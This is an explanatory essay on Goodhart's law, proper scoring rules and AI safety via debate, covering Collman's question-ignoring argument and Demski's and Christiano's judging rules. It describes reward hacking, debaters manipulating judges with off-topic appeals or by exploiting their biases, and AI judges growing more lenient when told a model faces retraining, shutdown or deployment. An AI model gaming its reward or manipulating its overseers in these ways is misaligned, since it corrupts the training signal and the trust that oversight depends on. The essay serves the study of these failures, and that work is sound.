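# When a judge rewards the answer it wants instead of the correct answer to the question

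## Goodhart's law and the judge who prefers one answer

Many ways of getting answers rely on a judge, meaning the person, group or computer model that decides which answer earns the reward. Forecasting tournaments pay the best forecasters, and AI companies train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' replies. These arrangements work only to the extent that the judge rewards correct answers. If the judge rewards something else, people and machines that are good at earning rewards get good at supplying that instead.

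Suppose the owner of a toll bridge asks several engineers whether the bridge can carry lorries for another ten years. The owner would lose the tolls if the bridge closed, and gives next year's inspection contract to the engineer who wrote the most reassuring report. Even if nobody lies, engineers who tend to find cracks lose the work, and engineers who sincerely think that old bridges are mostly fine keep it. After a few rounds, the reports contain very little information about the bridge.

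The *target* is what the reward should promote, here a correct answer to the question asked. The *proxy* is what is measured and rewarded instead, such as a verdict, a rating or a vote. For the engineers, the proxy is the owner's approval. *Ground truth* is the correct answer as one could know it independently of the judge. For the bridge, it will be available in ten years, much too late to settle the contract. A *stake* is anything a judge or forecaster gains or loses depending on which answer wins, regardless of whether that answer is correct. The owner's stake is the toll income.

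### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to it to a paper he wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

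Goodhart's law was originally about monetary regularities. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned repost that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, describes how central banks in the early 1970s began to fight inflation by steering the quantity of money. Each country picked the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. The recollection also calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

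Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper's model, a regulator cannot observe the goal directly, so they accept only cases that score above a threshold on a proxy.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests.

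*Extremal* failures occur when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that underestimate wind speeds above the range they were designed for. A rule linking measured wind to storm damage may therefore work at ordinary wind speeds but fail in a severe storm.

The *causal* variant occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that applies well to judged answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative writers have more to say, but a judge who rewards length will get longer answers that are no better.

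The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with its own goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the payment.

The harm depends on the kind of error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since one can discount high scores using standard probability, and the highest-scoring option may still be the best choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare, the law is weak. If it follows a power law, where huge values occasionally occur, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation between measure and goal turns negative among the top scorers, so a higher score points to a worse option.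 For judged answers, the harm therefore depends in practice on whether a judge would give some rare answers enormously high scores for reasons other than correctness.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection has some force here. In the regressional case, the winning answer is slightly worse than its score suggests, which is a minor problem compared with a reward that favors wrong answers and so defeats the purpose of asking the question.

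The corresponding term in machine learning is *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat the true objective and the proxy reward as separate functions of a model's output. They say reward hacking happens when training shifts the model towards outputs that score high on the proxy but get worse on the true objective. They also cite a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimising the proxy must lower expected performance on the true reward. High proxy reward usually goes with real quality early in training, but the two diverge as the optimisation gets stronger.

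These accounts do not quite fit one part of the toll bridge story. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator wants to achieve the goal and uses a proxy because it lacks knowledge. The bridge owner, who is the judge here, might know which report is correct. An engineer who writes soothing reports gives the owner exactly what he wants, so the behaviour counts as reward hacking only from the standpoint of somebody else, such as the lorry drivers, who wanted the question answered.

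### Three reasons a judge rewards the wrong answer

A small model keeps the possibilities apart. Give every answer a correctness value, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The judge does not see this value directly and works from an estimate, which equals the correctness value plus an error. Each answer also has a value to the judge that has nothing to do with correctness. The reward is the sum:

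reward = correctness + judge's error + value to the judge

An optimiser, which may be a training algorithm or an ambitious engineer, picks the answer with the highest reward from those it can produce. Suppose the bridge in fact needs repairs within two years. The numbers below are invented.

| Report | Correctness | Owner's error | Value to the owner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs repairs within two years | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
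| Safe if inspected every year | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Safe for ten years | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

If the engineers can think only of the repair report and the yearly-inspection report, the correct answer wins, even though the owner is both mistaken and biased. Once somebody finds the ten-year report, the correct answer no longer gets the highest reward. A wrong answer wins whenever the judge's error about it plus its value to the judge exceeds the same sum for the correct answer by more than 1, and a wider search is more likely to find such an answer. An answer that doesn't address the question can also win if it is valuable enough to the judge in some other way.

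The gap between reward and truth can come from three places. One is the error term, which arises when the judge cannot tell which answer is correct. This matters even when the errors are unbiased. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, describes such a case, a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates are typically off by $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates are typically off by $100. The action with the highest estimate will be one of the losers about nine times in ten, because picking the highest estimate favors the options that the judge understands least.

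A stake in the outcome, such as a bet or a fee from one side, can also make a judge prefer one answer. The bridge's owner has such a stake, because the tolls are worth the same whatever the condition of the steel.

The remaining source is the judge's concern for how the verdict will affect the world. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) gives the example of an Ebola outbreak, where different forecasts provoke different responses and so lead to different numbers of deaths. The forecast that minimises deaths might not be the most accurate one, so a judge with nothing personal to gain could still want the alarming forecast to win. Personal stakes and effects on the world are often linked, since the bridge owner loses tolls only because a closure follows from the verdict. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. One can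 replace a judge who has a personal stake with one who has none, but the new judge will presumably also care about deaths.

Only a judge who cannot tell which answer is correct is making a mistake about facts. Better evidence, more time and more expertise reduce the error term but don't change an answer's value to the judge. An owner with perfect knowledge of the bridge would make no error, but would still give the ten-year report a reward of 1.1 and the correct report 1.0.

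Making correctness count for more has the opposite effect. If the owner's estimate of correctness counts ten times as much, the correct report scores 10 and the ten-year report scores 4.1, which is ten times the owner's mistaken estimate of 0.3 plus the 1.1 the report is worth to the owner. The owner's preference no longer decides which report wins. But this helps only because the owner's estimates, though off, rank the correct report highest. If the owner honestly believed the ten-year report more than the repair report, the extra weight would make the wrong answer win by a larger margin.

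### Paying for honest forecasts

When the correct answer eventually becomes known, answers can be scored against it instead of on the judge's impression. Weather forecasting was an early example. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that the scoring systems of the time tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to predict the weather. Brier argued that a good scheme should not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way.

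Brier proposed having forecasters state probabilities and penalising the squared distance between the probability and what happened. In a sample of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecasters scored 0.19, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasters got credit for distinguishing the rainy occasions from the dry ones.

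Brier's score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *strictly* proper if no other report does equally well. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper scoring rules in 1956 for questions with finitely many outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery later extended the characterisation to outcomes in general.

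The quadratic version for a yes-or-no question shows why honesty pays. Let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who reports the probability q receives 1 − (o − q)². If the forecaster believes that the true probability is p, the expected payment is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²]

which rearranges to

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report q appears only in the last term, a penalty that is zero when q equals p, so the honest report is best. Because the penalty is the square of the difference between q and p, it is tiny for small departures from honesty. A report that differs from p by 0.01 receives a penalty of only 0.0001.

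Now give the forecaster a stake: on top of the accuracy payment, the forecaster gains c times q, so that higher reports bring in more money or more goodwill. The part of the expected total that depends on the report is −(q − p)² + cq. Its slope is −2(q − p) + c, and setting the slope to zero gives

q = p + c/2

with a ceiling at 1, since no probability can exceed that. A forecaster who believes 0.3 and has a stake of c = 0.4 reports 0.5. Honesty would bring 0.79 in expected accuracy payment and 0.12 from the stake, or 0.91 in all. The report of 0.5 brings 0.75 and 0.20, or 0.95. There is no stake so small that it leaves the report alone, because the gain from shading grows in proportion to the shading while the penalty starts out at practically nothing.

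The arithmetic is the same whether c comes from the forecaster's own stake or from the judge's preference. If a judge scores forecasts accurately but adds a bonus for high numbers because it likes them, a system that learns from these rewards will drift to p + c/2, even with no stake of its own.

One remedy is to multiply the accuracy payment by 10 and leave the stake unchanged. The slope becomes −20(q − p) + c, so the best report is p + c/20, which is 0.32 for the same forecaster. The distortion falls from 0.20 to 0.02, though no multiplier removes it entirely, and the expected accuracy payment rises from about 0.8 to about 7.9. The method also requires the outcome o, so it can't be used where that outcome never becomes known.

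*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) proposes cancelling the stake instead. The decision maker designs a payment that, added to what the expert gains from the decision, makes a proper scoring rule. In the example above, that means deducting c times q. This requires knowing c. If the decision maker deducts 0.3 times q when the stake is 0.4, the forecaster who believes 0.3 will report 0.35. Boutilier finds that a decision maker who is unsure of the expert's interests cannot in general guarantee a truthful report, but can limit how far it strays from the truth. The limit gets tighter as the combined score curves more sharply, and multiplying the accuracy payment by ten is one way to sharpen the curve.

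In real decisions, the outcome often changes only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Boutilier describes a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the forecaster, who is paid by the quadratic rule, believes the chance is 0.3. Reporting just over 0.5 lowers the expected payment by about 0.04 (0.2 squared), so any kickback above that makes lying worthwhile. A forecaster who believes 0.1 would need at least 0.16. A small kickback therefore distorts forecasts in close cases, where the forecast can change the decision, and the forecaster stays honest in clear-cut ones. Accuracy on many easy days would be poor evidence that the forecaster is honest on the hard ones.

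A scoring rule can also stop being proper because of how scores are averaged over time. Sempere and Lawsen found this on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform that averaged each forecaster's penalty over the time a question stayed open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks; otherwise the question runs for a year and closes with a "no". If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole average, so a low forecast brings a large penalty. If it does not, they make up only 2/52 of the average, so a high forecast during them adds very little. Someone who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74% in those two weeks. This happens even though nobody in the example has a stake in the event and the truth eventually comes out. The company behind the platform told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of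 the flaw. It had raised the problem during an earlier forecasting tournament run for the US government, but the other participants had voted against correcting it.

Proper scoring rules may also fail to reward honesty when the forecast itself changes the event. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) reserves the term "strictly proper" for forecasts that have no such influence, and examines whether the rules still make honesty the best policy when forecasts do have it. In a made-up example, a respected forecaster publishes a probability q of a bank run, and frightened depositors bring the real chance to 0.2 + 0.6q. The only report that matches the chance it produces is 0.5, and its expected penalty under the quadratic score is 0.25. Announcing that a run is impossible lowers the chance to 0.2, and announcing that it is certain raises the chance to 0.8. The expected penalty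 is 0.20 in both cases, so either false announcement scores better than the accurate one. The score also gives the forecaster no reason to choose between the two false announcements, even though a run is four times as likely after the second.

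## Debates in which the judge cares about more than the question

When a judge is training the AI system that answers, each verdict teaches the system what to say next time. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, posted by Joe Collman on the forum LessWrong on 27 January 2021, argues that this is a serious problem for debate, a well-known proposal for getting correct answers from AI systems that know more than their judges. According to the post, if the systems are good enough, the winning reply will usually have nothing to do with the question.

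### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge and the winner gets the reward. The method is meant to get round a limit of human feedback. People can train an AI by rating its work only if they can tell good work from bad, and for hard enough tasks they can't. A second AI could point out flaws that the human would miss, but it might be wrong or lying, so the first AI needs a chance to reply, and so on.

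In the simplest version, two systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so Alice can gain only what Bob loses. Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model that learns by playing against itself. After training, users can skip the debate and take the system's opening answer.

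Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can follow each step. Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty should win.

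They also give a theoretical reason for hope, in which a simple algorithm that can only do quick calculations takes the place of the human judge. If the algorithm checks single answers, it can handle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once found. If it judges debates between perfect players, it can handle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which contains all problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The judge sees only one path through the tree of arguments and counterarguments. The debaters pick that path because it is where they disagree.

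A first experiment used an image classifier as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, it was correct 88.9% of the time.

All of this helps a judge who doesn't know enough. Irving and colleagues mostly have the same kind of worry about human judges, who may believe what they want to hear or lose track of a technical argument. Collman grants that debate might solve these problems and asks what a well-informed judge would then do.

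### The question-ignoring argument

The argument is about debates with free-form replies and a human judge who is a consequentialist, meaning someone who chooses actions by their expected results. Giving a verdict is also an action, so this judge chooses the verdict they expect to be best for the world, whatever the instructions say. When little is at stake, the judge still follows the instructions, because breaking them has some downside and would gain little.

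Collman argues that there is always a lot at stake when the debaters are very able, because a system with far more knowledge than its users will nearly always have information more valuable than the answer to the question they asked. This may become true fairly early, once the system is better than its users at working out what they should ask next.

We also have no reason to expect that the most valuable thing to say will relate to the question. People ask about what is on their minds, but a fact they have never thought of could matter much more.

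The last premise is that the verdict shapes later replies. The judge has already read both replies and can act on the useful one even if it loses, so the judge only has to decide which kind of reply to encourage.

In Collman's example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob describes something people could do immediately to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding this reply is best by the judge's own values. The judge's instructions are to select the reply that best answers the question, but Collman expects that the judge could be persuaded to select Bob's. Bob's reply is a *question-ignoring answer*, which wins because it is valuable to the judge even though it doesn't answer the question.

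Bob could say "4" first and then go on to the catastrophe. Collman responds by supposing that replies can be at most k bits long. Any bits Bob uses to answer the question are then unavailable for anything else, and the judge is in effect choosing the k-bit reply whose selection would improve the world most. The question rarely affects that choice, though it can do so by making some information shorter to state. Someone who has just asked for 2 + 2 will understand "4", whereas anyone else would need "2 + 2 = 4". The shorter wording matters only if the information was almost worth including anyway.

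The arithmetic example illustrates this step poorly because "4" takes up almost no room. A clever Bob would probably include it, since that would spare the judge from breaking any rules. The length limit matters more for a question such as how to design a bridge, where a proper answer would fill all the available space.

Collman is more than 99% confident that the problem exists when debaters play perfectly before a human consequentialist judge. He is only about 70% confident that he hasn't missed a trivial fix and that the problem can't be safely ignored in practice. He expects any change to be gradual. Replies might first clarify the question, then adjust it, then add extra material, and only later ignore it.

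Once that happens, the trainers lose their main way of steering training. They normally get new training data by asking different questions, but if the replies don't depend on the questions, they would have to change the world to get different replies. They also lose the protection of asking only questions on which they trust honest answers to win. A dishonest debater can now search every subject for the claim that best exploits the judge's biases, and a marvellous plan to save the world would be a good candidate. Collman would welcome a perfect system that always told people the most useful thing, but worries about what happens during training, when the system is still far from perfect.

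### The judge's choice as an inequality

A simple model shows how much each premise contributes. Let n be the number of future replies that this verdict will turn from direct answers into unrequested information. Let v be the value of such information to the judge, a the value of a direct answer, and r the cost the judge attaches to breaking the rules. The judge picks the question-ignoring answer if

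n × (v − a) > r

The value of the information in the current debate is left out because the judge has that information whichever side wins. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | n | v | a | n × (v − a) | r | Winning reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very able debaters | 10 | 50 | 1 | 490 | 200 | Unrequested information |
| Less able debaters | 10 | 15 | 1 | 140 | 200 | Direct answer |
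| Very able debaters, well-chosen questions | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 200 | Direct answer |
| Very able debaters, training finished | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 200 | Direct answer |

A judge strongly attached to the rules has a high r, which postpones the problem but doesn't remove it if v keeps growing as the debaters improve. With r at 200, n at 10 and a at 1, the judge switches once v passes 21. If r were ten times as high, the judge would switch once v passed 201.

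A judge can pick the worse answer to a question without believing anything false. In a reply to a commenter, Collman imagines that the debaters, the judge and the people asking the questions are all in a burning building. The question is what time to have lunch. Alice convinces the judge that there is a fire, and Bob says that one o'clock would be best. Both may well be right, and the judge may agree that Bob gave the better answer to the question. Nearly any human would still pick Alice, to encourage warnings about fires and discourage talk about lunch while the building burns.

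So deciding which reply is the better answer is separate from deciding which should win. In the reward formula used for the toll bridge, the judge's error is zero here. Bob gets 1 for correctness, while Alice gets 0 for correctness and much more than 1 for value to the judge. Debate is designed to shrink the judge's error, and it could eliminate that error without changing who wins.

One commenter thought that perfect play would look much worse than this. Debaters under that much pressure to win might find words that damage the judge's mind, or produce a plan with a hidden mistake, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine whose proof divides by zero. Collman agreed that debate can fail in many ways, but the argument is about what happens even if debate works. He also considers the exotic failures much less likely when the judge sees only about 1,000 characters from each side.

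Ignoring questions also makes it harder to notice a *misaligned* system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. If good systems always answered the question, a reply on some other subject would be a warning sign. Suppose that 1% of systems are misaligned, that these ignore 10% of questions, and that good systems ignore 0.1%. A single ignored question then raises the probability that a system is misaligned from 1% to about 50%. But if good systems ignore half of all questions and misaligned ones ignore 60%, the probability rises only to about 1.2%. These figures are invented too, but they show why Collman worries that if judges sometimes rightly reward non-answers, it will be harder to spot the cases in which a debater manipulated the judge.

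### Objections and replies

Several readers of the post objected. One said that the judge can use both replies, whichever one wins. This reader would probably have declared "4" correct and still have been very interested in what Bob had to say. Collman agreed, and said that the case for Bob rests on the training signal. This narrows the argument, because the judge still has Bob's information if Bob loses, so the catastrophe it would prevent cannot justify the verdict. The judge has to care about how one verdict affects later replies, and that effect may be small in a long training run.

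Another reader asked whether one could appoint judges who don't think about their verdicts in this way. Collman replied that in the burning building example, the judge only needs to think that it is crazy to discuss lunch, and doesn't need an elaborate theory about signals and incentives. If the judge doesn't come up with the reasoning, a debater can supply it.

A sharper objection is a dilemma. Collman says that a consequentialist judge would select answers that ignore the question, and that this is probably bad. But a rational judge who knew it was bad would not do it. So either such verdicts are fine, or the judge is irrational or has been manipulated. If the judge has been manipulated, the problem is the manipulation, not the judge's concern for consequences.

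Collman replied that he had meant consequentialists in general, not just perfectly rational ones, since every human has inconsistencies that an optimal debater would exploit. A judge can also believe that ignoring questions is generally bad and still think that this case is an exception, sometimes correctly. Humans cannot bind themselves in advance to refuse all exceptions. Adding an overseer doesn't help much, because debaters will then win by arguing for exceptions that persuade both the judge and the overseer.

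The reply argues convincingly that the judge's good intentions don't settle the matter, because each exception may be worth making on its own, but together they make the trainers lose the ability to ask questions. But the commenter makes a fair point about the harm. If nobody could manipulate the judge, a system that ignored questions would be strange but useful. The more worrying version of the argument therefore requires a judge who cares about consequences and whom a debater can mislead about them.

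The argument also requires training to be still under way. A reader who had assumed that the debaters were already trained couldn't see why the judge would care about future answers. If training is over, n in the table is zero and the direct answer wins. Collman said he was mainly concerned with training. If the training signal is the only persuasive reason to ignore questions, he would expect debaters who know that training has ended to go back to answering. The reader was less sure, since a policy learned in training might persist after the reason for it has gone. This matters a good deal in practice, because in the original proposal people use the system only after training.

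Collman also considers an objection to his own argument: the judge has no need to hurry, because people could get the same information later by asking a suitable question. He replies that delay loses a great deal. He roughly estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about two stars per second permanently out of reach, and that each second of delay in reducing the risk of extinction loses far more than that in expectation. Even without these numbers, an able debater could make a case for speed.

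The objection is stronger than this reply allows, though. Users can ask, "What is the most useful thing you could tell us?" A direct answer to that question would be about as valuable as anything the system might volunteer, so v − a would be close to zero. Collman's argument is therefore strongest when people ask about small matters, and unfortunately, training a system to answer ordinary questions requires asking it many questions of that kind.

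The judge might also reason that breaking the rules would ruin the training. Collman finds this plausible, but thinks it supports a mixed policy better than strict obedience. The judge could reward direct answers some fraction of the time and more valuable non-answers otherwise. A debater could add that the system only needs practice at answering important questions, so rewarding something else does no harm when the question is trivial. Collman expects the case for following the rules to win only when the non-answer is not too much more valuable than the direct answer.

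People might also get all the work they need from debate before any of this happens. Collman thinks this is unlikely and would want a strong argument before relying on it.

### Possible remedies

Collman lists several remedies but doesn't consider most of them promising. One is to throw away the output whenever a human judges it. The human verdict then serves only as training feedback, and people see a reply only when an AI that predicts human verdicts has judged it. This adapts the counterfactual oracle, in which nobody acts on the predictions used for scoring. It would work if the judge wanted Bob to win so that people could read Bob's reply. But the judge wants to encourage similar replies in future, and the feedback still does that, so the inequality stays the same.

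Another option is a judge who follows rules on principle. Collman calls this imaginary judge Kant 2.0, after the philosopher who held that some duties apply whatever the consequences. He worries that a good enough debater could talk such a judge out of the principle. He also worries that the judge's values would shape the answers, and that someone so inflexible might reward a correct answer that is dangerous to reveal. Having a second judge, who does care about consequences, filter the answers afterwards might deal with dangerous information. Collman still doubts that any human would stick to the rules in all circumstances, and wouldn't want a system built on the values of one who did.

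That last step seems too quick. Exam markers have a high r while they are marking, so they give no credit for a brilliant essay on the wrong subject, but they aren't inflexible in the rest of their lives. The doubt about persuasion is harder to answer, because no exam candidate has ever been able to offer a marker a real way to prevent a catastrophe. Careful selection of judges could therefore delay the problem, as Collman accepts, but nobody knows for how long.

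Restricting the answers works better. If Alice and Bob can only say yes or no, or choose from a list, neither can submit a plan to save the world as an answer. The judge could still choose the wrong option because of its consequences, but Collman thinks the restriction removes the problem for practical purposes. However, the method has serious drawbacks. It suits only questions whose possible answers people can list in advance. Other questions might take twenty rounds of yes and no, and people may prefer a faster but less safe system. The restriction can even be dangerous when the question rests on a misunderstanding and the only safe answer is to say so.

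A third participant could argue for following the rules, but it isn't clear how to train this advocate without a human judge whose verdicts are already reliable. There is also reason to expect little from the advocate. If a persuasive argument for the rules existed, the debater who gave the direct answer would use it and win, and debaters would learn to answer directly. So if the best debaters ignore the question, no argument for the rules usually persuades this judge. An advocate could still correct some verdicts by always making an argument that works, say, 30% of the time, which is too weak for a debater to rely on.

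Collman thinks that getting reliable answers from highly capable debaters probably requires a non-human judge. This judge would have to serve human values within fixed limits rather than simply apply those values to each verdict. He had no design for one, but recent experiments with language models give some idea of how it might behave.

Studies of legal cases offer some encouraging evidence. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares a GPT model with human judges on the same court case, in versions that vary the applicable law and which party deserves sympathy. The model followed the law in every version, and the human judges never did better. Sympathy made no significant difference to either. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers told GPT that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Its decisions still didn't depend on how sympathetic the defendant was, but the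 instruction made it stop following precedent as it had before, though it still mentioned precedent in 89% of its explanations. Apparently a judge can be unaffected by a consideration it was told to weigh and still follow the rules less closely. Sympathy for a defendant is also a much weaker temptation than the one in Collman's argument.

Other evidence suggests that AI judges do respond to the consequences of their verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models label the same 1,520 replies as safe or unsafe under different prompts. Some prompts included a sentence saying that low scores would get the judged model retrained, that low scores would get it shut down, or that high scores would get it deployed to millions of people. In the largest shift, one judge flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful replies when the prompt didn't mention consequences and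 23.3% when it mentioned deployment. The added sentence made judges more lenient or left them unchanged in 58 of 72 comparisons, though grouping the unchanged cases with the lenient ones makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is.

One of the judges wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search through 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences. Reading a judge's reasoning might therefore not reveal why it departed from the rules. The judges' behaviour also differs somewhat from what Collman predicts. A judge weighing consequences should become stricter when a harmful model is about to reach millions of people, but these judges mostly became more lenient. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to avoid conflict. Replacing a human judge with a model thus removes human motives, but the model may have dispositions that nobody chose.

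The remaining idea is to have the judge rule on single steps. In an ordinary debate, the problem recurs in every turn, because a debater can use each statement either to justify earlier claims or to offer something new and valuable. Collman expects the best debaters to stop justifying a claim once further justification is worth less than the next new claim. The transcript would then fill with important but poorly supported claims. This might be acceptable for ideas that people can test cheaply and safely, but no debater would have much reason to check that the tests are safe.

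Some versions of debate split an argument into small parts and show the judge only one of them. A judge who saw the conclusion that the rules should be broken, but not the argument for it, would probably keep following the local instructions. Collman expects the judge's wider aims to have less influence in these formats, but does not rule out that a superintelligent debater could persuade a carefully chosen judge in 1,000 characters. Irving and colleagues note that debate keeps its theoretical power when judges can follow only a few statements at a time, but that humans restricted in this way may make more mistakes.

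### What experiments have tested

Collman hoped somebody would find a way to test the argument without assuming its conclusion. No experiment that does this appears to have been published. LessWrong lists many later posts under *Debate (AI safety technique)*, but no title mentions such a test.

In most recent debate experiments, the effect could not occur. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge debates about little-known scientific and technological developments, and collected 507 decisions across their five human experiments. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while an exchange with a single AI expert arguing for one answer did not help. This is good evidence that debate can reduce a human judge's error. But the judges chose between two fixed statements,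 so a debater could not win with an answer on another subject. The debaters also weren't being trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train their debaters, but on maths problems and with an AI judge.

A direct test would need free-form replies, judges who believe that their verdicts train the system, and an off-topic reply that has real value to them. The last is the hardest to arrange, since researchers don't have world-changing advice to offer. They could start with smaller temptations, such as information that would save the judge money in later rounds, and raise the value until judges stop rewarding the direct answer. That would give a rough estimate of r for ordinary people, though not for the stakes Collman has in mind.

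## What a debate judge should reward

Collman's judge thinks too much about how a verdict will shape later replies, but ignoring that effect causes a different problem. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) considers a judge who wants only the correct answer and always picks the side that seems more likely to be right. Demski thinks of this as the ideal way to judge, but argues that it would train the debaters badly.

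### Honest verdicts on a long sum

In Demski's example, the judge can add two numbers but no more, and wants AI systems to add long lists. Ideally, one debater, Alice, states a total and supports it with totals for the two halves of the list. If either half's total is wrong, the other debater, Bob, says so, and they split that half again until they reach a pair that the judge can add. Demski asks why the debaters would learn to argue like this.

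Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the total of a list of numbers. Alice says 92. Bob says 91, with 50 from the first half and 41 from the second. A distrustful judge can check that 50 and 41 make 91, but cannot check either half. A longer debate produces more claims about parts of the list and a few more pairs of numbers the judge can add, but these still don't settle the total, so Bob gains nothing from the breakdown. Early in training the judge is right to be distrustful, because both debaters make many mistakes. Even catching Alice in a mistake does little for Bob, because his own total may be wrong too.

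A trusting judge can give accurate verdicts and still fail to reward honesty. Suppose that late in training, Alice answers first and gives the correct total 99 times in 100, which leaves Bob defending a wrong one. When Bob objects, the judge reasonably expects him to be lying and sides with Alice. These verdicts are 99% accurate, but Alice would also win with a wrong total, so the reward no longer gives her a reason to be honest. Demski allows that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but would want to see the argument for it.

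Another rule, borrowed from school debating, is that a claim stands unless somebody refutes it, and a refutation stands unless somebody refutes that. This rewards whoever speaks last. Alice can save a false claim about the second half for the final turn, when Bob can no longer answer.

Demski had more hope for a rule under which the first debater to say something the judge considers false loses. If neither debater does, the judge gives an honest verdict. This rule should make liars lose and teach debaters to stay honest for longer. But Alice can say "92" and refuse to explain. The judge cannot tell that 92 is false, while every step of Bob's breakdown adds a statement that might be wrong. Alice then wins by saying as little as possible if the judge trusts her more to begin with.

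### Judging only the disputed claim

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, answered Demski the next day with a rule that depends on how many rounds are left. If none are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If rounds remain and nobody challenges a claim, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate one round shorter. If somebody challenges a claim, the debaters argue about that claim alone, and whoever wins that argument wins the debate.

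The numbers 17, 9, 11, 13, 6, 15, 12 and 8, invented here to fit Demski's totals, add up to 91. Alice says the total is 92.

| Claim under debate | Alice's support | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers make 92 | The first four make 50 and the last four make 42 | The last four make 42 |
| 6, 15, 12 and 8 make 42 | 6 + 15 = 21 and 12 + 8 = 21 | 12 + 8 = 21 |
| 12 + 8 = 21 | None | The judge adds 12 and 8, gets 20, and Bob wins |

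The judge does one addition instead of seven. A list of 1,024 numbers would need nine splits to get down to a pair, and the judge would still do only one addition. Alice can't win by giving sums for the two halves that don't add up to 92, because Bob would challenge that step and the judge can check it too. Bob can't win by challenging a true claim either. If Bob disputed the 50, Alice could split it into 26 and 24, and both would be correct.

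The judge has found only that 12 and 8 do not make 21. Alice could have made another mistake elsewhere that cancels this one, in which case 92 would be right. Christiano's rule makes Alice lose anyway, so the verdict is not quite the judge's honest opinion about the total. Losing teaches Alice to give only support that survives a challenge. If this training works, the winning answer is also the correct one, and a judge who knows that it works will honestly believe the winner.

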